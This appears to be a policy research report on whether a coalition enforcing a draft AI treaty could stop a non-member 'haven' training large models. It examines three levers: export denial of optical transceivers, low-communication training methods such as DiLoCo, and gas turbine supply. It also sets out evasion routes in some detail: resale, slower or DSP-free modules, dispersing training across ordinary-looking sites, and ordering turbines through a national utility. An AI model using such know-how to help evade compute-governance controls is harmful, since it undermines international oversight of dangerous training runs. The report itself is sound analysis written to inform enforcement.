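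These shares show how hard it would be for the United States to manage without Chinese modules, but they are much less useful for judging whether one haven could get enough. Caixin Global reports a forecast of more than 63 million modules shipped in 2026, over 60% of them at 800 gigabits or faster. The example 100 MW site has 242,000 of these faster modules, about 0.6% of the number forecast, and a maker too small to appear in the table could supply them.

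### The US plan to ban Chinese modules

In 2026 the US government considered trade restrictions to keep Chinese optical transceivers out of American data centers. It worried that China could use them to steal data, plant malware or interrupt service.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US communications, would impose the ban through its Covered List of equipment that poses a national security risk. Most electronic devices need FCC authorization before anyone can import or sell them in the United States, and listed equipment can't get it. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains that models authorized before a listing can still enter the country, so buyers can keep ordering them.

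Reuters reported the plan for transceivers on August 4. Innolight's shares fell by as much as 16% the next day, according to The Next Web's *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres*. The same day, China's Ministry of Commerce announced countermeasures on other goods and services. It began reviewing exports of drones and their key parts to the United States case by case, and added six US entities to a countermeasures list. It also barred a testing company from doing business in China because it had worked with the FCC, and opened a security review of imported printing software and office equipment.

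Beijing presented these steps as a reply to earlier US restrictions, including the FCC's ban on foreign drones and the listing of 43 Chinese companies over forced labor. None covered transceivers, lasers or indium phosphide. The steps show that China was willing to retaliate during the dispute, but not what it would do if the United States banned Chinese modules.

In September, several news outlets reported that transceivers had avoided FCC restrictions. A typical headline was *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* (Lee, 2026). The reports were based on *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), a rule the FCC had adopted on July 22, nearly two weeks before Reuters reported the transceiver plan. The rule was separate from the plan, so it doesn't show that the government had dropped the plan.

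The July rule affects some transceivers. It denies authorization to new devices that contain "logic-bearing hardware components" from certain companies on the Covered List. The definition covers almost any digital part that runs faster than 9,000 cycles per second, including the DSP in a transceiver. A new switch with a Huawei transceiver would therefore be denied authorization. But Innolight and Eoptolink are not on the list, according to 华尔街见闻's *FCC靴子落地，国产光模块可以松一口气了？*, a Chinese trade article. The FCC considered banning parts from any company under the control or jurisdiction of a foreign adversary, which would have covered both firms, but declined to do so for now.

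Microsoft, other companies and trade groups have lobbied against the transceiver plan, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026). The FCC had not published a final rule as of November 11 and was considering covering modules that carry 3.2 terabits per second, according to 凤凰网's *微软游说美政府叫停中国光模块拟议禁令，称或拖慢AI数据中心建设* (2026). Morgan Stanley expects volume production of those modules to begin in 2028. Members of Congress from both parties have also proposed banning Chinese transceivers from sensitive federal systems.

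A ban limited to 3.2-terabit modules would do the United States little harm at first, because no data center depends on them yet. InternetUA's *Microsoft закликає Трампа не блокувати китайські деталі через загрозу зриву запуску дата-центрів* (2026) adds that the ban would give American manufacturers time to expand. A coalition could likewise restrict future products before anyone relied on them, but this would barely hinder a haven that can build with the modules already on sale.

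### An import ban and an export denial

A broad import ban on Chinese transceivers would hurt the United States. Counterpoint Research thinks Western makers could not replace Innolight's and Eoptolink's output within 12 to 24 months, and that new clusters could start several quarters late. Analysts cited by Caixin Global think non-Chinese makers could fill only 20% to 30% of demand. Many cloud companies have already bought their AI chips, and the Information Technology Industry Council, a US lobby group, warns that those chips would sit idle without transceivers.

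Some of the people making these warnings have an interest in the outcome. The lobby group represents companies that would pay more for modules, and *What Washington risks by tightening tech curbs on China?* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, uses the same warnings to argue against US restrictions generally. Still, it's hard to see how American buyers could quickly replace suppliers that make most of the fast modules, especially when everyone is short of lasers. One module maker, which has three production lines, told Nikkei Asia that it would need about 20 new ones to meet a single client's forecast orders to 2028.

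Denying transceivers to a haven would cost the coalition far less. The coalition's data centers could keep buying from the same suppliers, and those suppliers would lose only the haven's orders. TrendForce expects the market for AI-related transceivers to reach $26 billion in 2026, according to KrASIA. If the example site accounts for 0.6% of that market, the same as its share of fast modules, the suppliers would lose about $160 million in sales.

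The United States can stop an optical transceiver at its own border, but one shipped from an Innolight plant in Asia to a haven may never pass through US territory. To block that sale, the United States would have to persuade China or the country where the plant is, or put pressure on Innolight itself.

The United States has two ways to put pressure on Innolight. The first is access to American customers, who provided 61.7% of Innolight's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, or about 12 billion yuan ($1.8 billion). The example site's whole order would be worth less than a tenth of one quarter's American sales. Innolight would almost certainly refuse to supply the haven if it were free to choose, but Beijing might not let it choose. A smaller firm that sells only in China would have no American sales to lose.

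The United States could also tell Broadcom and Marvell to stop selling DSPs to any module maker that supplied a haven. Cutting off a minor manufacturer would do the United States little harm, but cutting off Innolight would do a great deal, because American data centers would lose Innolight's modules too.

An import ban would weaken both kinds of pressure. Once the United States had shut a Chinese company out of its market, the company would have much less reason to refuse to sell to a haven. TrendForce expects US restrictions to push newer Chinese suppliers toward their home market and worsen overcapacity there. Manufacturers with idle production lines and no American customers would be harder to stop from supplying a haven.

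### Ways around a refusal

A plain copper cable can carry 800 gigabits per second for only two or three meters. Cables with signal-boosting chips in their plugs reach somewhat farther, but US firms such as Credo, Broadcom and Marvell make many of those chips. Copper can't connect a whole building, but it can reduce the number of transceivers a haven needs. If the builder put the leaf switches beside the racks, copper could replace the first of the three links for each accelerator, cutting the number of transceivers between the example site's accelerators from 221,000 to about 147,000.

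A smaller cluster would save a larger share of its transceivers. With 128-port switches, 8,192 accelerators need only two layers of switches, so using copper for the first link leaves one optical link per accelerator. That takes about 16,400 transceivers, a third of what the same cluster would need with three layers and no copper.

A haven with no transceivers could still connect a few neighboring racks. Four connected racks of 72 accelerators, each accelerator as fast as an H100 and running at half its top speed, would reach the draft treaty's limit on a training run in about 81 days with 16-bit arithmetic, or about 41 days with 8-bit arithmetic. Communication between the racks might slow the training somewhat.

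A haven could use older, slower transceivers, because network cards and switches can generally run below their top speed. These transceivers are plentiful. Makers shipped more than 20 million modules of 400 gigabits or faster in 2024, according to Caixin Global. Counterpoint Research says Chinese cloud companies still mostly use 100- and 400-gigabit modules because US chip controls limit the size of their clusters. That gives Chinese factories a reason to keep making these modules. By the earlier estimate based on Cisco's figures, halving the speed of every link would lengthen training by about 28%, which is too little to prevent a forbidden run.

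**Modules without a DSP.** Linear pluggable optics leave out the DSP, the part that Chinese firms find hardest to make. The chips in the switch and network card do the signal processing instead. This design works best over short distances and needs a switch with good signal processing, so a haven using very old switches probably couldn't combine the two workarounds. 华尔街见闻 reports that Eoptolink is developing such products.

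A haven that could buy switches with built-in optics, known as co-packaged optics, would need fewer separate modules. NVIDIA, Broadcom and TSMC lead this technology, and 华尔街见闻 describes Chinese firms as weak in the chip manufacturing it requires. If co-packaged optics replaced pluggable modules, a coalition without China would have more control than it does now, because it could withhold the switch and its optics together.

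That change will take years. Bank of America, quoted by KrASIA, expects sales of co-packaged optics to grow from $100 million in 2026 to $15 billion in 2030. Most industry executives KrASIA interviewed think pluggable modules will remain in use for a long time because they are easier to replace. One said it isn't feasible to repair an optical engine that fails inside a switch. A haven that bought switches with co-packaged optics would save on modules but might later have to replace whole switches.

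Innolight and Eoptolink have built high-volume production lines outside China, in Thailand. According to 华尔街见闻, Innolight and other leading suppliers have also expanded in Malaysia, and by 2025 their plants outside China could meet US demand on their own. These plants may not allow the suppliers to avoid a US import ban, because the FCC's recent category listings cover goods made in any foreign country unless the government approves an exception, and its company listings include foreign subsidiaries.

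Chinese-owned plants in Thailand could help either side in an export denial. If Thailand joined the coalition, it could stop their shipments even if China objected. If Thailand stayed out, the haven could order from them. A haven that already hosted a module plant would be in an even stronger position, since it could take the plant's output until the imported lasers and DSPs ran out.

### A coalition with China and one without

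A coalition that included China, the United States and Japan would control most assembly, nearly all advanced DSPs and most lasers. It could require every manufacturer to report large orders and refuse those from the haven, and no important supplier would remain outside the coalition to expand and fill them. Scher and colleagues propose such a coalition.

The haven would then depend on resale and smuggling. The industry moved from 400-gigabit to 800-gigabit and faster modules in less than a year, KrASIA reports, so data centers will have large numbers of older ones to sell. Each module stores its maker's name and serial number in a small memory chip. Inspectors who found a module in the haven could use this information to trace the original buyer, but usually only after the cluster was running.

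Without China, the coalition could still withhold DSPs and many of the best lasers. This would badly hurt China's export industry and might eventually limit how many fast modules it could make, but it would be far less effective against a single haven. Chinese laser makers have a 16% share of capacity. If all of it were suitable for 800-gigabit modules, they could supply lasers for about 25 sites like the example. Much of that capacity is probably for slower products, but a haven needs only a small part of it and can use slower products too. A Chinese module maker that could no longer buy DSPs could draw on its stock or switch to slower or DSP-free designs.

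China could also respond by refusing export licenses for indium phosphide. Laser makers in the United States and Japan would then have to compete for wafers from elsewhere, in a market already short of them. The shortage would affect the coalition's own data centers long before it affected a haven that needed a few hundred thousand modules. The coalition would have to decide whether delaying that haven was worth a dispute over the supply of most of the world's fast transceivers.

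## Can a model be trained over slow links, so that network controls matter less?

Models can be trained over slow links, which makes network controls matter less, up to a point. In low-communication training, groups of accelerators train separately for many steps and exchange updates occasionally, so the links between groups can be a hundred times slower than usual. Researchers have trained models of up to 72 billion parameters this way over the internet. A haven using these methods would need far fewer fast switches and transceivers. It would still need fast links inside each group, and it might need more computation to produce an equally good model.

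### Why ordinary training exchanges data at every step

The results that copies of a model combine after each training step are gradients, lists of numbers that show how to change each parameter to reduce the model's errors. In this method, called data-parallel training, k workers (groups of accelerators that each hold a copy of the model) average their gradients before changing any parameters:

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ) ÷ k

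If the workers process equal amounts of text, this average equals the gradient that one machine would have calculated from the step's whole batch. Without the exchange, the workers' copies of the model would begin to diverge after one step.

The gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters, so exchanging it over slow links takes too long for large models to be trained this way. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers a model with 671 billion parameters trained over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second. Each gradient exchange would take about eight days, and the whole run about 5,000 years.

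A rich builder can solve this problem by buying more networking equipment. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10 GW training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, with an ordinary gradient exchange at every step. Neighboring sites would need links of 6 petabits per second, or 7,500 channels of 800 gigabits per second, and each site would need 240 large switches. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. But a haven under embargo couldn't easily copy this design, which relies on the equipment that the coalition would withhold.

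### How DiLoCo works

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, changed the training method instead of the network. DiLoCo stands for Distributed Low-Communication training, and most later methods build on it. It works in rounds:

1. All workers start with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each worker trains alone on its own share of the data for H "inner" steps, using AdamW, a standard method for updating language models. Worker i finishes with parameters θᵢ.
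3. Each worker subtracts its new parameters from the old ones, Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ. The workers then exchange these changes and average them: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δₖ) ÷ k.
4. The workers make an "outer" update to the shared parameters, and the next round begins from the result.

The outer update uses Nesterov momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. The running total v starts at zero:

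v ← 0.9 × v + Δ

θ ← θ − 0.7 × (Δ + 0.9 × v)

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00 and two workers move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The average change is 0.08, so averaging the two copies would give 0.92. In the first round v is also 0.08, and the outer update gives 1 − 0.7 × 0.152, or about 0.89, which is farther from 1.00 than either worker moved it. Douillard and colleagues found that this outer update worked much better than plain averaging.

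The workers use the slow links only in step 3. With H set to 500, they communicate 500 times less often than in ordinary training. But the process is no longer mathematically equivalent to training on one big machine, so only experiments can show whether the models are as good.

### How much bandwidth this saves

For a model with 100 billion parameters, each exchange involves sending 200 gigabytes at two bytes per value, or 1,600 gigabits. This takes 160 seconds over a link of 10 gigabits per second. If the workers exchange data once every 100 steps, the transfer time averages 1.6 seconds per step. Compressing each value from 16 bits to four cuts this to 0.4 seconds.

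This estimate leaves out the return traffic. Each worker also has to receive the average, and if the workers pass data around in a ring, each sends nearly twice the size of the model. That brings the communication time back up to about 0.8 seconds per step. If all the workers send their changes to one server over a single link, the exchange takes longer with every worker added.

It also ignores that workers can keep calculating while the data travels, which helps the haven. If the exchange finishes in time, they don't have to wait. Without this overlap, the workers in this example would stop for about 80 seconds after every 100 steps.

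*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) comb-ined overlap and four-bit compression with a method that divides the model into fragments of a few layers each and sends one fragment at a time, which avoids bursts of traffic. In a simulation of a 100-billion-parameter model, this method kept the accelerators calculating 95% of the time over links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second, while ordinary training needed 300 gigabits per second to do the same.

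The original DiLoCo, without those improvements, needs faster links. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) simulated it. The table gives the link speed, in gigabits per second, needed to keep accelerators calculating 95% of the time.

| Model | Exchange at every step | Every 100 steps | Every 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
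| 10 billion parameters | 222 | 23 | 9 |
| 405 billion (Llama 3) | 324 | 34 | 13 |
| 671 billion (DeepSeek-V3) | 687 | 72 | 28 |

Even the 72 gigabits per second in the last row is less than a tenth of what one 800-gigabit transceiver carries.

The improvements don't work in every combination. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes an attempt to use the overlap from Streaming DiLoCo without the fragments. Training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model broke down after 500 to 900 steps, depending on the settings. The overlap alone also saved almost no time on slow links.

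### Are the models as good?

In the 2023 experiments, Douillard and colleagues trained a model with 150 million parameters on eight workers that exchanged data every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same data, computation and time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

That comparison makes DiLoCo look better than it should, because the ordinary run used a batch eight times larger than usual, which uses data inefficiently. When a single worker used the same amount of computation to take eight times as many small steps, perplexity fell to 14.72, but training took eight times as long. DiLoCo was faster than that single worker but wasted some computation.

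Streaming DiLoCo matched ordinary training on a larger model, one with a billion parameters. Using two workers and 250 billion tokens of text, both methods reached a loss (the logarithm of perplexity) of 2.45. Ordinary training exchanged 4,418 terabytes of data, compared with 11 for Streaming DiLoCo. Douillard and colleagues estimate that over a link of 1 gigabit per second, the ordinary run would take 1,097 hours and the Streaming DiLoCo run less than nine.

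But two workers is an easy case. Charles and colleagues varied the number of workers and tuned each method separately for models of up to 2.4 billion parameters. The table shows how much higher or lower DiLoCo's loss was than that of ordinary training on the same amount of text.

| Parameters | 1 worker | 2 workers | 4 workers | 8 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
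| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

Loss rises with the number of workers, but the penalty shrinks as models grow. Charles and colleagues expect this trend to continue. I'd be cautious about assuming it holds for the largest models, because the penalty for four workers was slightly bigger at 10 billion parameters than at 4 billion. However, they hadn't tuned either model directly.

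Loss falls slowly as computation grows, so even these small percentages represent a substantial amount of computation. By the formula Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training, using about a fifth less computation would raise loss by 1.1%. Epoch AI estimates a larger penalty, with going from one worker to eight equivalent to losing a third of the computation, so a run would need 1.5 times as much to compensate.

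### Training runs over the internet

Several groups have trained models on computers in different places, connected by the internet. Prime Intellect, a US company, trained INTELLECT-1 with DiLoCo on up to 112 H100s at 14 locations. Nous Research's Consilience uses another method, in which the computers communicate at every step but send the largest changes first and save up the small ones. The largest such run in both model size and computation is Covenant-72B, according to its paper, *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026).

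The table compares these with two models trained in ordinary data centers. The computation column uses the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Training | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1.0 trillion | 0.6 × 10^23 | Internet | 32.7% |
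| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Internet | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Internet | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | Data center | 65.5% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion | 2.0 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | Data center | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B did slightly worse than both data center models on some other tests, including HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a passage. The models learned from different text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of slow links, but it does show that slow links didn't ruin the model. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and *ImportAI 449* calls Covenant-72B a model that users would have enjoyed in 2023 or 2024 but might find old-fashioned in 2026.

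An average of 17 workers contributed to each round, and each worker had at least eight NVIDIA B200 accelerators. They trained for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then spent 70 seconds exchanging data. INTELLECT-1's workers waited more than eight minutes per exchange for a model a seventh of the size. Covenant's exchanges were faster mostly because the workers compressed their data. Each worker sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values, rounded to two bits, and saved the rest to add to later updates.

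Lidin and colleagues say that the links carried at most 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. These speeds don't fit the other figures. With 12 bits to mark the position of each value, one worker's update is about 2 gigabytes, and downloading 19 of them at 500 megabits per second would take ten minutes. Downloading them in 70 seconds would take more than 4 gigabits per second, so the reported speeds may actually be in megabytes. Even 500 megabytes per second is only about half a percent of the speed of one port at the example 100 MW site.

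Google's results are closer to what a well-equipped haven could do. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions, more than 20 times faster than it could have with conventional methods. The regions were connected by links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, speeds that Douillard says existing internet connections between data centers can reach. 0G, a blockchain company, advertises a training framework for larger models, of 107 billion parameters, but a company's description of its own product is weaker evidence than a finished model that anyone can download and test.

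All of these runs are small by the standards of leading AI companies. In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest internet runs had used about a thousandth as much computation as training models such as xAI's Grok 4. It expects gathering enough accelerators from volunteers to be a bigger obstacle than bandwidth. A haven that already owned thousands of accelerators wouldn't face that obstacle.

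The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a much lower limit of 10^24 operations. Training Covenant-72B used nearly half of that. At the reported pace, the run would have taken about 81 days, and the same workers would have reached the treaty's limit in about 170 days.

### Where these methods run into trouble

**Each worker needs fast internal links.** Training stores about 12 bytes per parameter for the model and the AdamW optimizer's records, or 1.2 terabytes for 100 billion parameters. Holding that much would take at least five of NVIDIA's Rubin accelerators, which would exchange data many times within each training step. *Agora* (2026) gives speeds of hundreds of gigabytes per second for links inside a server and tens for links between servers.

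A haven with modern racks already has these links. The 72 accelerators in a Vera Rubin rack have a total of 20.7 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A trillion-parameter model needs 12 terabytes, which leaves some for working data. The rack's scale-up network connects the accelerators, so one rack can serve as one worker.

DiLoCo needs another eight bytes per parameter for the outer update. Douillard and colleagues keep this data in ordinary memory and load only the fragment in use into HBM, which adds about 2% to the HBM needed for a 100-billion-parameter model.

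Some researchers have split a single copy of a model across machines connected by slow links. According to Epoch AI, Pluralis Research trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way, compressing the data passed between layers by up to 100 times. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) combines similar compression with the method behind Covenant-72B and finds only a modest loss of quality, but in models of at most one billion parameters. Nobody has shown that this works at the size of leading models.

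**More workers bring diminishing returns.** In the 2023 experiments, perplexity was slightly worse with 64 workers (14.96) than with 16 (14.91), even though the larger group used four times as much data and computation. Extrapolating from the estimated penalty for eight workers, Epoch AI calculates that training with 10,000 would need six times as much computation, but that is far more workers than any experiment has used.

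Newer methods may reduce the penalty of training over slow links. In *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026), each worker exchanges small parts of its model with a few others instead of all of them. As the number of workers grows, each contacts more partners but keeps its messages small, which limits the loss of quality.

**Slow and broken sites delay the rest.** In the original DiLoCo, every worker must wait for the slowest before starting a new round. But skipping missing updates does little harm. When Douillard and colleagues randomly dropped half of all updates, perplexity rose by 2.1%.

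*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google, 2026) describes a training method in which workers don't wait for one another. A central program collects fragments from whichever workers are ready and gives more weight to those that have processed more data. The paper simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, or one failure every 26 seconds across the system. Eight workers did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training that can continue without the failed chips. Models trained with the two methods under these conditions had similar scores on text tests, at 69.8 and 69.7.

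The team also mixed two generations of Google's chips, with the slowest running 18% behind the fastest, and added random delays. Waiting for every worker before each update left the chips busy 84% of the time. Not waiting at all kept them fully busy but lowered the average text score from 54.4 to 51.4. A short grace period, which let most workers join each update, raised the score to 55.3 with no idle time. A haven with a mix of smuggled, old and Chinese accelerators could benefit from this approach, although its software would have to run on all of them.

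### Reinforcement learning and inference

Much of the computation in modern AI development goes into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to the best answers. Most of this work needs little networking, because the machines that generate answers download the latest model, work independently and send back text. Only the machines that update the model have to exchange gradients.

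The generating machines don't need the newest version of the model. Epoch AI says these machines often use a version two to five updates old, so they can keep working while the next one downloads. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes and can be downloaded in 51 seconds at 10 gigabits per second.

Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, a model of that size, with more than 800 machines or groups of machines generating answers. Generating the answers took four times as much computation as training on them, so about 80% of the computation needed no fast links between locations. Prime Intellect trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in one place, so the company evidently preferred not to use slow links when it had an alternative.

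Generating answers depends heavily on memory speed, so a shift toward reinforcement learning makes switches less important to a haven and HBM more important.

Inference, or answering users' questions, needs even less networking between groups, because each group can use its own copy of the model. A large model still needs fast links within the group, as in Huawei's CloudMatrix 384. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026) explores splitting one copy across the internet, but a haven with complete racks would have little reason to do this.

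### Which network controls still work

The example 100 MW site has 512 racks, which its builder could connect in several ways. The table assumes 128-port switches and optical links throughout, and uses Epoch AI's estimate that every eightfold increase in workers raises the required computation by 50%. The last column shows how long the site would take to train a model that matches one trained with 10^24 operations in a single cluster.

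| Arrangement | Fast switches | Fast transceivers | Computation needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster | 1,440 | 221,000 | 1× | about 8 hours |
| Eight clusters of 64 racks | 864 | 147,000 | 1.5× | about 11 hours |
| 512 separate racks | none | none | 3.4× | about 26 hours |

Eight clusters need fewer switches because each is small enough to need only two layers of switches instead of three. The separate racks would still need ordinary network equipment, perhaps at 10 gigabits per second, but such equipment is common in offices and a coalition couldn't realistically withhold it. The 3.4-fold penalty is a guess, since no published experiment has used close to 512 workers with a large model. If it were ten times worse, the run would still take less than two weeks.

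Low-communication training therefore weakens any control that relies on denying a haven fast scale-out switches or transceivers, whoever makes them. It also makes large orders for this equipment a less reliable warning sign, because a haven could build without placing any. Limits on port speed would be weakened most, because accelerators in these experiments stayed busy even over slow links.

Such controls would still hurt a haven that wanted to compete with the leading AI companies. At a 3.4-fold penalty, a 100 MW site would train models about as well as a 30 MW site with a fast network. The haven would also have to solve engineering problems that only a few teams have worked on.

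The scale-up network is harder to do without, but the coalition can't withhold it separately from a haven that buys complete racks.

A training run that works over slow links can also be spread over many small sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that large data centers appeal to regulators because they are easy to detect and have few owners. A haven could divide its accelerators among ordinary-looking buildings, or recruit volunteers abroad, as Covenant did with at least 70 participants. The draft treaty would apply to some of those volunteers in member states, because it requires owners to move a cluster to a declared facility once it has the computing power of 16 H100s, and eight B200s exceed that.

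None of these methods reduces the accelerators, HBM or electricity that a given training run needs. The penalty for using many workers means that the run needs more of all three or takes longer. Ten 10 MW sites use at least as much power as one 100 MW site, although each needs a smaller power connection.

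## Could withholding gas turbines leave a data center without power?

Withholding gas turbines could delay havens short of electricity by a few years, but it would leave almost none without power. Three companies make most large turbines, and customers have booked most of their output for years ahead. But a haven can use electricity from its existing power plants or generate it with equipment that many other companies make.

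### How a gas turbine works

A gas turbine works much like a jet engine, except that it turns a generator instead of pushing an aircraft. A compressor draws in air and squeezes it to about 20 times normal pressure. Burners mix the air with natural gas and ignite it, and the hot gas expands through rows of blades, spinning a shaft that drives both the compressor and the generator. The exhaust is still around 600°C, so many plants use it to boil water for a second turbine driven by steam. This "combined cycle" turns about 60% of the fuel's energy into electricity, compared with about 40% for a gas turbine alone.

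Large power plants use heavy-duty turbines. The biggest produce more than 500 MW each, so two could power a 1 GW data center.

The blades just behind the burners are the hardest part to make. The gas around them can exceed 1,500°C, above the melting point of their nickel alloy, and they spin at 3,000 or 3,600 revolutions a minute. Air from the compressor keeps them from melting. It flows through narrow channels inside each blade and out through tiny holes, forming a cooler film over the surface. A ceramic coating also protects them.

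Ordinary metal consists of many small crystals, and under heat and strain it stretches and cracks where they meet. Makers therefore cast many of these blades as a single crystal. They pour molten alloy into a mold around a ceramic core shaped like the cooling channels, cool it slowly from one end so that only one crystal grows, and then dissolve the core with chemicals. A stray crystal or a shifted core can ruin the blade. Few foundries can do this reliably, and the leading ones, such as Howmet and Precision Castparts in the United States, also supply jet engine makers.

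GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan sell most of the world's heavy-duty turbines. Banks and insurers prefer designs that have run for years in other plants, which makes it hard for a new company to win its first orders. South Korea's Doosan Enerbility started developing a large turbine in 2013 and didn't have one in commercial service until 2023. A haven starting from nothing would probably take longer.

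Bloomberg Government's *GE Vernova and Trump Team in Talks on Making More Gas Turbines* (2026) describes GE Vernova as one of three global manufacturers. The shortage is also helping smaller manufacturers. Italy's Ansaldo Energia has returned to the US market (Patel, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*, 2026). South Korea's Doosan has overtaken Siemens Energy in US gas turbine orders, according to a headline on the Russian technology site that published ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). A coalition that wanted to control the supply would therefore need Germany, Italy and South Korea as well as the United States and Japan. Chinese and Russian makers would still be outside it unless their governments joined.

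### The queue for new turbines

GE Vernova's queue of gas turbine orders and reservations has nearly doubled in a year. The company reported that the queue grew from 62 to 83 GW in the last quarter of 2025, then reached 100 GW in March 2026, 116 GW in June and 122 GW in September.

| Maker | Queue | Reported | Latest quarter | Delivery for new buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 122 GW | October 2026 | 11 GW signed, 5 GW shipped | Selling places for 2032 |
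| Siemens Energy | 69 GW | August 2026 | 15 GW booked, 6 GW shipped | About three years |
| Mitsubishi | 35 GW (large turbines) | August 2026 | 10 large turbines ordered | No date given |

The GE Vernova figures come from *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%* (Ehsan, 2026). The others come from *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026), which also gives a figure of 32 GW for Mitsubishi.

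The spring quarter was even more lopsided for GE Vernova, which signed contracts for 20 GW of turbines and shipped 3 GW. In July its chief executive, Scott Strazik, said the company had contracted more than half of its 2031 output and needed more time to judge 2032. By October it had sold several production slots for 2032. It now expects to have at least 130 GW under contract by the end of the year.

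Siemens Energy's autumn results also show continued growth, with new orders up 18.8% over the year and a backlog that reached 164 billion euros (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*). The backlog covers everything the company sells, including grid equipment.

All three makers are expanding, though cautiously. GE Vernova plans to raise its annual output from 20 GW to 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026). Mitsubishi aims to double its 2024 capacity. Makers had more factory space than orders for much of the past decade, so they have reason to fear building too much. GE Vernova would need about six years to clear its 116 GW backlog at 20 GW a year, or nearly five if it meets its expansion targets.

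These waits limit what a refusal can achieve. A haven that ordered from Siemens Energy today wouldn't get its turbines until about the end of 2029, even if the coalition allowed the sale, so refusing the order wouldn't reduce the haven's power supply before then.

### Cancelling a place in the queue

A buyer pays a deposit for a slot reservation, which secures a future spot on the production line, and later turns it into a firm order. In June 2026, GE Vernova's queue held 116 GW, with 63 GW in reservations and 53 GW in firm orders. Customers had converted 10 GW of reservations into firm orders during the previous three months.

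A coalition could ban its turbine makers from accepting a haven's reservation, converting the reservation into an order, or shipping the finished turbine. The later it acted, the more the haven would lose. A haven whose slot was canceled a few months before delivery would have waited years for nothing, and if it later gave in, it might have to start again with a slot for 2032. To encourage the haven to comply quickly, the coalition could instead suspend the slot and return it if the haven accepted inspections by a certain date.

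While the shortage lasts, a maker could probably resell a canceled slot at a higher price, since GE Vernova expects to charge about 50% more per kilowatt for its 2026 orders than for its 2025 orders. If a maker had already built a turbine to a haven's specifications, the coalition might have to compensate the maker, but another buyer with the same grid frequency could probably use the turbine.

Enforcement would be harder if buyers could freely resell their places in the queue for turbines. A haven could pay a developer in another country for a place near the front. The coalition would need turbine makers to approve every transfer and check who was really paying.

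A haven could also order turbines without mentioning the data center. About 80% of GE Vernova's gas customers are traditional ones such as utilities, and only 20% are buying for data centers, according to Ehsan. A haven's national utility could order turbines for its ordinary grid, install them where it had promised, and send the extra electricity to the data center without diverting a single turbine. To prevent this, the coalition would have to withhold turbines from the whole country, which would also harm civilians, as withholding transformers would.

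### Powering a 1 GW site without the big three

A 1 GW site would have ten times as many accelerators as the example 100 MW site, or about 369,000. At $40,000 each, roughly the price of NVIDIA's B300, they would cost $14.7 billion. The table compares ways of powering such a site. Its costs are rough, and some cover only equipment while others cover a complete plant.

| Source of power | Equipment for 1 GW | Rough cost | Rough wait |
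|---|---|---|---|
| Existing power plants | None | $500 million a year | Months |
| New heavy-duty turbines | 2, plus a spare | $2.4 billion or more | 3 to 6 years |
| Turbines based on jet engines | 30 of 34 MW, plus spares | $1 billion, plus installation | 1 to 3 years |
| Piston engines | 54 of 19 MW, plus spares | $2 billion | About 2 years |
| Fuel cells | Thousands of small units | $3 billion | Under a year to 2 years |
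| Solar with batteries | 5.2 GW of panels, 19 GWh of batteries | $6 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Chinese turbines | 20 of 50 MW, plus spares | No public price | Uncertain |

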